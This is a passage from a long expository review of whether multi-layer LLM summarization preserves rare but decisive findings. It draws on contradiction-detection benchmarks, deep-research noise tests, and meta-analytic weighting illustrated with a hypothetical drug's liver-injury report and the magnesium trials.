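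Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, came closer to summarization by telling each model in the chain to share "the important parts" with the next. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps and ran each chain 100 times. One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, in which they marked 26 facts and other details. On average, 8.8 of these remained in the final text, which was about 50 words long.

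Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving details settled at around nine of the original 26. A constant survival rate can't produce this pattern. At 0.8 per step, fewer than one detail would have been left by then. Some kinds of detail were evidently much more likely to survive than others. The name of the city always survived, while percentages, quotations, claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared. The half-life of claims and hedges, the time it takes for half of them to disappear, was one step. One of the three claims came from a councilman who had voted against the project and thought its timetable unrealistic. In a tree with only three layers, these early losses matter far more than what happens by step 100.

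In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara used a text that set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and 59% of the texts still acknowledged trade-offs. They counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, which is a rough measure. They also report that when arguments of different strength appeared together, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones vanished. A decisive finding could also vanish if it looks weak, for instance because an earlier summary left out its sample size.

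When a model rewrote the final text for a human audience, the number of details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8, as one would expect if it had only the shortened text to work from. People rated the texts that had passed through the chain as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides the best evidence that losses like these are avoidable. Each model had to pass on a short brief of twelve facts in full, six times in a row. A strong model still had at least 97.3% of the facts at the end in every message format tested, and it lost none when the prompt told it to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. A very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%.

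But copying twelve facts is much easier than choosing which facts to keep. Zeng concludes that chains collapse only if the model is weak or the job requires changing the content, and a node that merges ten reports into one summary has to change a lot. Faithful copying also preserves errors. When Zeng put a wrong name into the small model's messages halfway through, it was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

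These experiments leave open whether the damage comes from shortening the text or from doing so repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the two using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single AI agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, enough to state all the rules. All six models tested learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, a chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

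Liu then let the writer of each note read the records of every earlier round, but kept the 300-character limit. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two stronger of three models, on the games where the chain had lost the most. One model's notes stated 47% of the facts about the rules, up from 24%. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

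The games tested whether models could work out a rule, not whether they would report a contradiction, but the difficulty resembles that of the liver finding and the advice about blood tests. A clue from one round may mean nothing until someone compares it with a clue from another, and a writer who has only one clue has little reason to keep it. Liu recommends rewriting a summary from the full record each time instead of building on the last summary. That is practical for eight short rounds of a game, but in the drug example the final node would have to read all 1,000 reports, which the tree was supposed to avoid.

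## Do language models report a contradiction planted in their sources?

Researchers can plant a contradiction to measure more directly how often a summarization tree would lose the liver report, which the regulator can't learn from the relay experiments. They insert a conflicting finding at a known place in a set of documents that otherwise agree, run the summarizer and check whether the output mentions it. They can also check every layer of the tree to see at which merge the finding disappeared.

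Most published tests ask the model whether the documents conflict. A node in the regulator's tree instead gets ten reports and an instruction to summarize them, so it would have to mention the conflict unasked. A model could answer the test question well and still leave the conflict out of its summaries.

### What a fair test needs

Counting how many planted conflicts turn up in the output isn't enough, because a summarizer that warned of liver injury every time would get a perfect score. A fair test needs a few comparisons:

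- A clean twin, meaning the same documents without the conflict. It shows how often the summarizer reports a conflict that isn't there.
- Different positions, both for the planted report within its group and for the finding within the report.
- Planted sources of different strength. The summarizer should give a two-year trial of 6,000 patients more weight than one doctor's anecdote. If it keeps both equally often, it is probably responding to how unusual they are.
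- A neutral prompt beside one that asks for conflicts.

*ConflictScore* (2026) includes such a pair of prompts. One asks for a report of up to three paragraphs on a set of documents, and the other also tells the model to hedge and acknowledge potential conflicts. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) pairs a request for a short answer with one for a balanced answer that treats all sources "with equal importance". That wording could backfire on the liver report, because giving ten reports equal weight can easily obscure the one that matters.

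The same work also includes prompts that give the model one source at a time. If a model leaves out the liver injury even when the liver report is its only input, merging did not cause the omission.

(Other planting experiments vary how many sources take each side, delete facts from clinical notes, or mix correct and misleading documents, as RAMDocs does. They mostly address other questions.)

### When the prompt asks about conflicts

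Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether models could check a set of retrieved documents for contradictions before using them. They built 1,867 sets, 700 of them without contradictions, and asked each model to answer yes or no on whether a set contained one. Claude 3 Sonnet did best when told to think step by step. It detected 56.6% of the contradictions, and 95.1% of its "yes" answers were right, which implies false alarms on about 5% of the sets without contradictions. Without the step-by-step instruction, it detected only 29.6%. The same instruction cut Llama 3.3 70B's detection rate from 53.5% to 19.8%.

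Some of the conflicts appeared only when three documents were read together. In one example, one document says a family always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, and another says they ski every winter. Both could be true, but a third document says they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. This is like the liver enzyme and the heart medicine, where neither fact looks alarming alone. Three-document conflicts were harder for models to detect than direct conflicts between two documents, of which the best model caught 89%. Most models also did better when the contradiction concerned a document's most important statement instead of its least important one, so they may miss a contradiction about a liver finding in a table of side effects.

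In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions, such as changed deadlines and reversed policies, in 50 synthetic legal documents about an invented aerospace company. Their best detector, which combined a small classifier with GPT-4o, caught 89.5% of contradictions within a document and 76.5% of those between documents, but about a third of the conflicts it reported between documents were false alarms. Gokul and colleagues had instead found conflicts within a single document the hardest to detect, but the two tests differ in too many ways to say which result is typical.

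The legal detector's task was also easier than a summarizer's, since it compared pairs of sentences. A program first matched each sentence with up to five similar ones to avoid checking every pair. "Thirty patients developed serious liver injury" doesn't much resemble "Patients need no routine blood tests", so a filter like this might never pair them.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly why tests should include clean twins, the unaltered originals. The researchers made over 7,500 altered contracts and asked four models whether each altered or original contract contained a discrepancy. On one of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for at least 90% of the altered contracts. But its overall accuracy was between 47% and 50%, no better than chance, and the published scores imply that it also answered yes for about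 95% of the originals. Some of the originals may have contained real drafting mistakes, but a test using only altered contracts would still have made the model look highly accurate.

Vague instructions cause some of these false alarms. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), a prompt that didn't define "contradiction" led a model to flag two sentences as contradictory because one named WhatsApp's Irish company and the other its American one. Adding a definition raised the share of correct flags from 17.1% to 25.0% for a Gemini model and from 9.1% to 26.3% for a GPT model, so about three in four flags were still wrong.

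The false alarm rate matters a lot in a tree because every merge can raise a false alarm. The regulator's tree has 111 merges (100, then 10, then 1). At a 5% rate, someone would have five or six false alarms to check. At 95% there would be more than 100, and the regulator would soon stop reading them.

Real case files look harder than most of the planted examples. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 14 tasks built from real environmental enforcement cases. GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall score, got 97.3 out of 100 for extracting facts from several pieces of evidence but 26.4 for monitoring contradictions. The top five models all scored between 22.5 and 29.1 on that task. In one case about agricultural wastewater, a model had to consider where inspectors took the sample, how they did the rapid test and whether the treatment equipment was running.

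Another model graded the answers, and for open-ended tasks the grading criteria also covered reasoning and practical usefulness, so these scores aren't detection rates. But the gap suggests that a model can pick out every relevant fact and still fail to work out that two of them conflict.

### When nobody asks

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a simple test of whether models report a contradiction without being asked. A long text contained two conflicting answers to the same question, and the prompt didn't mention a conflict. With texts of about 1,000 words, the models nearly always gave one answer and didn't mention the other. Results were similar at 25,000 words, except that some models more often missed both answers.

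The prompt had told the models to answer with only a full name, which left little room to mention the conflict. Removing that instruction led the models to report the conflict more often, but they still left it out in the large majority of cases.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) uses a similar idea for long conversations. The model gets a question about a subject on which the conversation contains contradictory statements, but the question doesn't hint at the contradiction. The ideal response points out the contradiction and asks which statement is right. That suits a chat assistant, but a node in a summarization tree usually can't ask anyone, so it would have to pass both statements to the next layer.

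An older test is closer to the regulator's task because the model has to summarize many documents. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) generated collections of about 100 documents on one topic and controlled which facts, or "insights", went into which document. Models had to summarize the insights on a subtopic and cite the documents that contained them. Given a whole collection, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 out of 100 for covering the insights but only 18.0 on a joint score that also required correct citations. Two people scored 56.1 on the joint measure, though they read only the relevant documents. Current models would presumably do better.

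Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can preserve a lone finding. Laban and colleagues put every insight in at least five documents, so a summarizer that ignored anything mentioned only once could still get full marks. They also told each model how many bullet points to write, which matched the number of insights, and nobody could give the regulator's summarizer that hint.

Four of the works described so far include a prompt that does not ask the model to report conflicts: *Language Bias*, *Beyond a Million Tokens*, *ConflictScore* and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. Only the last two have the model synthesize several sources, and in both it works directly from the sources, not from summaries. No published test seems to have followed a planted conflict through several layers of summaries.

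### Deep-research systems

Deep-research agents search for documents, read them and write up a conclusion. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests what happens when one of those documents is wrong. An agent can answer each of its 100 questions only by combining several records. One question is which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The noisy version of this question adds one ordinary-looking document, such as a trade review, that names the wrong supplier.

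Four of the five models tested did well without the false document, and adding it cut their accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate with the false document present, but it still fell from 96.3% to 26.0%. The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of them on every question. However, it searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

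The researchers then varied the conditions for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No false document | 81 |
| False claim in a trade review | 12 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 |
| False claim in a hedged, anonymous forum post | 35 |
| Trade review, with a general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Trade review, with instructions to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67 and 64 |
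| Trade review, plus one document stating the true answer directly | 63 |
| Trade review, with all the true records supplied at once | 91 |

So one document can outweigh many, which is the reverse of what the regulator fears. The false document had an advantage because it stated an answer outright, while the truth was scattered across records. A liver report that opens with "This drug causes serious liver injury" may therefore carry much more weight than one with the same evidence in a table. The last row also suggests that GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence, which no node in a tree has.

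*DRNOISE* scores only the final answer. An agent that gave the wrong supplier but warned that the records disagreed would get no credit for the warning, so the results don't show how often agents mention a conflict.

Retracted papers are another kind of conflict, where the journal's notice contradicts the article. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly said that 82% to 88% had not been retracted. When given the full text, they wrongly identified 55 of 34,070 other articles as retracted. Thelwall didn't test whether a deep-research agent with internet access would look up the retraction notice.

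Citations are only a partial safeguard, because an agent could accurately cite a retracted trial. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim through its citation and the cited passage to the source's reliability.

### A test on the 1,000 reports

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on the constructed drug example.

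1. Write 999 reports that don't mention liver injury, and two versions of the remaining report. One contains the liver finding and the other has a harmless result of the same length in its place.
2. Build the whole tree with the harmless version and save all 111 summaries.
3. Swap in the liver version and redo only the three merges between that report and the root.
4. Redo the same three merges with the harmless version, to measure false reports and ordinary random variation.
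5. Repeat with the planted report in different positions, with stronger and weaker evidence, and with both the neutral prompt and the one that asks for conflicts.

Reusing the other 108 summaries reduces the work for 100 planted runs from 11,100 merges to 300. Each pair of runs also then differs only in the planted report and the model's randomness. This shortcut wouldn't work for trees like the one Wu and colleagues used for books, where a node's input also includes earlier summaries from its own level.

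The main outcome is whether each summary on the path to the root specifically states that the drug caused serious liver injury. Laban and colleagues gave half marks for partial coverage, which is reasonable for study tips but here could hide a summary's failure to state the injury specifically. The researchers should separately record whether each summary keeps the size of the trial and the number of injuries, and whether it states that the finding conflicts with the otherwise favourable results. They should also have a judge read only the root summary and decide whether to approve the drug, since a judge could read about the injury and approve it anyway.

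The liver finding contradicts the impression that the drug is safe, but it doesn't contradict any particular sentence in the other reports. A second version of the test could create a direct contradiction by adding a report that says all liver tests were normal.

Suppose the finding survives the first merge in 85 of 100 runs, the second in 75 and the third in 70. The survival rates among runs that still contained the finding before each merge are then 85%, 88% and 93%, so the first merge loses it most often. If the runs are independent, the overall survival rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. With 400 runs and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 74%.

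A hundred runs are therefore enough to distinguish a tree that usually keeps the finding from one that usually loses it, but not to compare similar designs. If a second tree kept the finding in 80 of 100 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true difference between 70% and 80% would take about 300 runs of each tree. Even if 100 clean runs produced no false reports, the true rate could still be 3% or 4%.

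The runs should also use many different findings. Repeating the test 100 times with one liver report would show how well that report survives, but not how well rare findings survive in general. If ten findings were run ten times each, a summarizer might keep the same seven every time and drop the other three. The 100 runs would then amount to ten observations, and the interval around the 70% survival rate would be about 40% to 89%.

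### Do planted conflicts resemble natural ones?

Many planted conflicts are blunter than real ones. Mantravadi and colleagues told their model to write a "hard and direct" contradiction and banned words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes". One document that Gokul and colleagues created says a basketball player entered his league's top five scorers on a certain date, and the next sentence says he didn't.

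Scientific reports rarely contradict each other this bluntly. One might describe a drug as "well tolerated" over six weeks, and another might describe abnormal liver tests in a few patients after a year. Both can be accurate. A reader has to know that liver damage can take months to appear to see that the second report casts doubt on the first. Tests with blunt contradictions probably overestimate how often models would catch this kind of conflict.

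However, people often miss planted conflicts too. Human reviewers found only 43% of the contradictions in the legal documents, and the two annotators who checked the three-document conflicts for Gokul and colleagues found 17 out of 40. Some of the conflicts they missed may have been subtle, but others may not have been contradictions. One published example has two identical paragraphs about a painter and a third saying that he devotes his life to a single pursuit. These seem compatible, but a model that answered "no conflict" would be marked wrong.

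Planted text can also be easier to spot because it reads differently from its surroundings. Mantravadi and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting documents whose wording became noticeably less predictable after the change. This makes the planted sentence fit in, but a model wrote the original documents.

It also matters whether the contradicting document is correct. The one planted in *DRNOISE* is false, while the liver report is true. A summarizer that always sided with the majority of documents would ignore both, which would look careful in *DRNOISE* but dangerous with the liver report. A test for the regulator should therefore include strong findings that ought to reach the root and weak ones that a good summarizer could reasonably play down.

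The best check would be to run the same summarizer on reports containing real conflicts that experts have identified, and see whether these conflicts appear in the summaries about as often as the planted ones. The reports would need to be recent or unpublished, so that the model couldn't restore a lost warning from memory.

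## Do automated syntheses count studies or weigh them?

Even a node that keeps the liver finding has to decide how much it should count for beside the other reports. The crudest method is *vote counting*, which means drawing a conclusion from how many studies point each way, without regard to their size or quality. A reviewer usually sorts the studies into those that found a statistically significant benefit, those that found a significant harm and those that found neither, then declares the largest group the winner. (A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large.)

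A language model can use vote counting without being asked to, because a sentence like "nine of ten reports found no problem" is short, accurate and easy to write.

### Why extra studies can make a vote count worse

Small studies often miss real effects. Suppose a drug works, but each study has only a 30% chance of finding a significant benefit. With 11 such studies, the chance that most of them find it is about 8%. With 21 studies it falls to 2.6%, and with 51 to about 0.1%. As studies accumulate, the share that find the benefit tends to get closer to 30%, so a majority becomes less likely. Viechtbauer (2016), in a lecture on meta-analysis, credits the general result to Hedges and Olkin, who showed in 1985 that vote counting eventually fails to find a true effect if each study's chance of detecting it is low enough.

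If the 11 studies are equally large and measure the same effect, pooling their results would detect it more than 99% of the time.

Rare harms are especially easy to miss. Suppose that over two years in the liver trial, 25 of the 3,000 patients on the drug developed serious liver injury, compared with 5 of the 3,000 on a placebo. A trial that gave the drug to 50 people for just as long, with the same blood tests, would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no serious liver injury. A vote count would still treat that result as a full vote for safety, and a few hundred such votes would outweigh the one trial large enough to find the harm.

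### Weighing by precision

Meta-analysts usually give more weight to more precise studies. The standard method is inverse-variance weighting:

pooled result = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / *SEᵢ*²

Here *yᵢ* is the result of study *i*, and *SEᵢ* is its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved that result. Halving a study's standard error quadruples its weight.

This version is called *fixed-effect* weighting, and it assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. *Random-effects* weighting assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, perhaps because the patients or doses differ. It adds the variance of those true effects, written τ², to each study's own variance:

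*wᵢ* = 1 / (*SEᵢ*² + τ²)

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) reproduce an example from a review by Cochrane, an international non-profit that publishes systematic reviews of medical studies. The example pools two trials of a cholera vaccine. One trial found that vaccinated people had 0.24 times the risk of cholera, and the other found 0.55 times. On the logarithmic scale used for pooling, their standard errors were 0.11 and 0.15. Fixed-effect weighting would give the first trial 65% of the weight and a pooled risk of 0.32. But the results were so far apart that the reviewers estimated the variance between the trials' true effects (τ²) at 0.33, much larger than either trial's own variance. Adding τ² to each trial's variance made the weights almost equal (50.8% and 49.2%) and gave a pooled risk of 0.36.

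The less precise trial was the larger one, with about 105,000 people against 64,000. Precision depends partly on how many people fall ill, so a summary that gives only the number of participants isn't enough to weigh a study.

Fixed-effect weighting works well in a summarization tree. Each node can pass up two totals, Σ*w* and Σ*wy*, and the next node only has to add them, so the root gets the same answer as pooling all the studies at once. Random-effects weighting can't work from these two totals, because τ² depends on how widely all the results are spread. Each study's result and standard error have to reach the root, which for 1,000 reports means up to 2,000 numbers per outcome. A program can easily handle a table of that size, but it won't fit in a 300-word summary.

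Meta-analysts also pool only studies that measured the same outcome. If the liver trial is the only one of the 1,000 reports that measured liver injury, it gets all the weight on that question. This protects a lone finding better than any choice of formula does, but the protection is lost if a node groups every outcome under "safety".

### Magnesium after a heart attack

Magnesium treatment shows how much a pooled result can depend on how the studies are weighted. Several small trials suggested that intravenous magnesium after a heart attack saved lives. According to *A Note on Cherry-Picking in Meta-Analyses*, Teo and colleagues pooled seven of them with fixed-effect weighting and found significantly fewer deaths. A larger trial, LIMIT-2, with 2,316 patients, also found fewer deaths within 28 days. Then ISIS-4, with more than 50,000 patients, found no reduction in deaths after five weeks.

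*The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* shows how the pooled result changed as trials accumulated. With the first 3, 5 and 10 trials, fixed-effect and random-effects weighting gave similar answers, and both showed a significant benefit. The results differed once there were 20 trials, including ISIS-4. In a later Cochrane review, whose figures appear in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, fixed-effect weighting showed no effect of magnesium on the odds of death (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04), while random-effects weighting of the same trials showed a one-third reduction (0.66, 0.53 to 0.82).

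An invented example makes the reason clearer. One huge trial with a standard error of 0.03 finds no effect, and 20 small trials with standard errors of 0.5 all find an odds ratio of 0.6. Fixed-effect weighting gives the huge trial 93% of the weight, and the pooled odds ratio is 0.97. If τ² is 0.2, random-effects weighting gives the huge trial only 10%, and the pooled odds ratio is 0.63, because the method treats the trial as a very precise estimate of the effect in just one of 21 settings.

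ISIS-4 was a minority finding in the sense that it was one trial of 20. Whether it should have settled the question depends on why it differed from the others. If the small trials were biased, for example because disappointing ones went unpublished, random-effects weighting gives the biased trials too much influence. But if magnesium works only under certain conditions, fixed-effect weighting could obscure a real benefit by giving most of the weight to one large trial that didn't meet them.

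Defenders of magnesium argued for the second explanation. *Lack of cardioprotection by single-dose magnesium prophylaxis on isoprenaline-induced myocardial infarction* points out that patients got magnesium before clot-dissolving drugs in LIMIT-2 but after them in ISIS-4. *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest* lists other proposed explanations, including the dose and length of treatment. These objections were reasonable, since a treatment meant to protect the heart when blood flow returns might well have to be given beforehand.

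However, a later trial called MAGIC also found no improvement in survival. Some of its high-risk patients couldn't have treatment to restore blood flow, so the order of the two treatments can't explain the result for them. A meta-analysis of 26 trials found no advantage from early or late magnesium. The Cochrane reviewers relied on the fixed-effect result and advised against routine use, though they called the effect uncertain at low doses and in patients who also had clot-dissolving drugs. *The impact of magnesium sulfate administration on outcomes in ICU patients* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) still describes magnesium's value in critically ill heart-attack patients as controversial.

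The case against a general survival benefit looks strong, mostly because a second trial reached the same result as ISIS-4. Neither formula could have settled the question alone. A node that passed up only "pooled odds ratio 0.66" would have omitted a 50,000-patient trial that found no benefit, while passing up only "0.99" would have omitted the reasons for looking again at timing and dose.

### Can language models match expert reviews?

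Polzak and colleagues tested whether language models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane's reviewers when given the same studies. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question is whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and the model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The model gets the full text of the relevant studies where it is freely available, and abstracts otherwise.

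The study tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All the models got the same 53 questions wrong. Reasoning models did no better overall than ordinary ones, and extra training on medical material generally made results worse.

Accuracy rose with the certainty that the reviewers had assigned to the evidence and with the share of studies that agreed with the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study agreed with the review and 41.21% of the time when none did.

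Weighing evidence can lead a review to an answer that none of its studies supports. Several small studies can each find nothing significant and still show a clear effect when pooled, as in the example of the 11 studies. Reviewers can also distrust a result that a single study reports with confidence. In one question that every model got wrong, the only study reported that methylphenidate, a stimulant, significantly reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, while the reduction with a placebo was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug worked better, but the reviewers' answer was "no difference". A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't establish that the groups differ.

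The result matters for minority findings because the liver report puts a summarizer in a similar position, where the right conclusion differs from what nearly all the documents seem to suggest. If models mainly repeat what most studies report, they will do well on ordinary questions and fail on this one.

But the figures don't prove that models count votes, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to measure agreement. They asked it to answer each question from one study at a time, and counted the study as agreeing if its answer matched the review's. Full agreement therefore means that DeepSeek V3 could already answer the question from any of the studies alone. If a question has only one study, this comes close to asking the same model the same question twice.

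The hard questions may also differ in other ways. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose, and such questions may often have low agreement. A model that only counted votes would get a question wrong whenever none of the studies, as it read them, gave the right answer. DeepSeek V3 got 41% of these questions right, so it was probably doing more than counting, although some of its correct answers could be lucky guesses.

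Polzak and colleagues then tried a more detailed prompt, instructing the model to act as a Cochrane author, describe each study's design and patients, and grade its evidence using a table that ran from reviews of randomized trials down to expert opinion. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

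The result is discouraging because people often hope to fix the problem this way. However, the new procedure also added a summarization layer. The model summarized each article separately and then answered from those summaries, while the basic prompt gave it the articles themselves. Some of the drop may therefore come from details lost in summarizing, and the experiment can't separate that loss from the effect of the grading instructions.

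Asking a model to grade evidence may also be a poor way to find out what it has detected about the evidence's strength. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover evidence strength from models' internal activity but not from their stated grades.

Another possible problem is that the models were trained on Cochrane's conclusions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a much larger test, built from 9,107 Cochrane reviews. Its designers plan to keep adding new reviews to address this problem.

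### Does the summary change when the evidence does?

Another way to test for weighing is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) did this with film reviews and clinical trials. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

For films with mixed reviews, researchers deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, and did the same with the negative ones. The tone of the models' summaries generally changed less than the balance of the reviews, and changed substantially only when the reviews shifted a lot.

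The medical version is closer to the regulator's problem. DeYoung and colleagues took 139 systematic reviews with conflicting evidence and removed trials so that the pooled result should change from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. A program then classified each summary as reporting a significant effect or not. GPT-4's summaries matched the correct pooled result in 64% of ordinary reviews but only 53% after the trials had been removed, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

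The classifier was unreliable. Its verdict matched the pooled result for only 68.6% of the summaries written by the human reviewers, so even a perfect summarizer might have scored well below 100%. DeYoung and colleagues also suggest that models may have memorized some of the original reviews, which would make them look better before the change than after it.

They proposed generating several summaries and choosing one that agreed with the expected conclusion, or giving no summary if none did. For the medical reviews, they estimated the expected conclusion by majority vote of the trials. This reintroduced vote counting, so such a filter would reject any summary that correctly sided with one strong trial against many weak ones.

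### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Several systems from 2026 instead use a language model to extract the numbers from the studies and ordinary software to pool them. In *AutoForest* (2026), for example, the user can check the extracted evidence and choose fixed or random effects, and a standard statistics package then calculates the result. Software like this can't switch to vote counting, so the remaining danger is that the model extracts the wrong number or attaches it to the wrong outcome.

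Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on that danger in *MetaRigor*. Their system keeps each result tied to its study, comparison, patients, outcome and time point through every stage. On seven complete test cases, it scored 77.01% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong results, which was 9.78 points above the best competing system. Seven cases are too few to show how well it would handle rare harms.

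Weights can also depend on more than precision. *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026) weights trials by how well their patients match those the decision concerns. Weighting trials of the cancer drug olaparib by their match to patients with pancreatic cancer changed the estimated risk ratio for vomiting from 2.18 to 1.97. A regulator deciding about patients over 70 might similarly give more weight to the few trials that enrolled them.

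Whatever the method, the summary has to include the counts. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how much weight models give to evidence when predicting events such as a coin toss. When three of the models were given only a rate, without the number of observations behind it, they assumed different numbers. "Liver injury in 25 of 3,000 patients" lets the next node weigh the finding, whereas a rate of 0.8% could come from a trial of 120 patients or 12,000.

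### Judging whether a study can be trusted

Inverse-variance weighting doesn't account for how well a study was run. A large trial that lost track of half its patients keeps its full weight unless someone intervenes. Reviewers therefore assess each trial's *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result.

Cochrane's RoB 2, the usual tool for assessing risk of bias in randomized trials, has 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five areas, and the overall rating is generally that of the worst area. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) say in *ROBOTO2* that trained reviewers need at least 30 minutes per trial. At that rate the regulator's 1,000 reports would take 500 hours or more, which makes automation attractive.

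*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on such assessments. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts' ratings of the five areas 67.9% of the time when it gave the ratings directly. When a program instead applied Cochrane's flowcharts to the model's answers to the individual questions, the match rose to 70.8%. A much smaller model, Qwen3 32B, improved from 34.9% to 58.4%. The change is simple to make, and the gains again suggest letting software apply any rule that can be written down.

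Huang and colleagues also checked whether each assessment followed the rules at every step, and only 45.13% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. This check measures consistency, so an assessment could pass even if it started from wrong answers. Most violations occurred in turning the individual answers into ratings for the five areas. In a separate test using the older version of Cochrane's tool, Gemini gave the wrong rating in 18.6% of the cases where it had picked out nearly the same supporting text as the experts.

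Experts often disagree with each other too. Two experts independently assessed the same 20 trials for Chintalapati and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. We can't expect an automated tool to match every expert when they differ this much.

The older models that Chintalapati and colleagues tested tended to be too harsh. They often answered that the risk was high or that the paper gave no information, even when it did. Polzak and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that models gave weak studies too much credit. The tasks and models differed, so both results can be right, but either error could hurt the regulator. A node that overrates weak trials lets them crowd out the liver finding, and one that is too harsh could dismiss the finding because its report doesn't describe how patients were assigned to groups.

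### When the lone study is wrong

Vote counting can also err the other way, by favoring striking results that are wrong. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example in which two small studies, with 50 participants between them, find large effects, while another, much more serious study with 550 participants finds almost none. A vote count would favor an effect by two to one.

The liver finding could turn out the same way. The first trial found five times the risk of serious liver injury with the drug. Suppose a second trial, ten times as large and with the same blood tests, finds 50 cases among 30,000 patients on the drug and 50 among 30,000 on a placebo. Fixed-effect weighting gives the second trial 86% of the weight, and the pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.81). A common version of random-effects weighting gives it only 54%, and the pooled ratio is 2.1 (confidence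 interval 0.44 to about 10).

As with magnesium, the regulator would need to know why the trials disagreed. If the first trial used a higher dose, or enrolled patients who already had liver disease, the drug may still be dangerous for some people. If the first trial's laboratory mixed up samples, the finding should lose nearly all its weight, just as its likelihood ratio fell when the report might have been worthless. In that case, a summary that reported the finding but omitted the second trial could keep a good drug from patients.

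## What happens to minority views when public submissions are summarized?

Suppose the regulator also invites public comments on the drug and receives 1,000. Ten people object to its testing on animals. One hospital pharmacist writes that four of her patients had liver failure soon after starting the drug. A language model then condenses all the comments into 300 words.

The ten objectors hold a minority opinion, and they can fairly ask for space in proportion to their numbers. One percent of a 300-word summary is three words, so they would get a short sentence such as "Ten people objected to the animal tests." The pharmacist has reported a minority finding. Whether it is true and would change the decision matters much more than how many people report it. If it meets both conditions, it may belong in the summary's first sentence.

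If another 300 people object to the animal tests, the objection deserves more space. But the regulator gains no new evidence when 300 more people repeat the pharmacist's story after reading it online.

Research on summaries of public submissions mostly concerns opinions. A summary could represent every opinion in exact proportion and still bury the pharmacist's report, so a good fairness score is only a weak sign that decisive evidence has survived. A bad score is more informative, since a model that drops unusual opinions may well drop unusual facts too.

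### How large is the gap for minority opinions?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing such summaries. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions, to write what they thought about topics such as tariffs, tipping and how AI had changed their lives. Eighteen models then summarized the opinions in batches of 10 to 300.

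Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one of the questions, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how well it reflected their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents an opinion.

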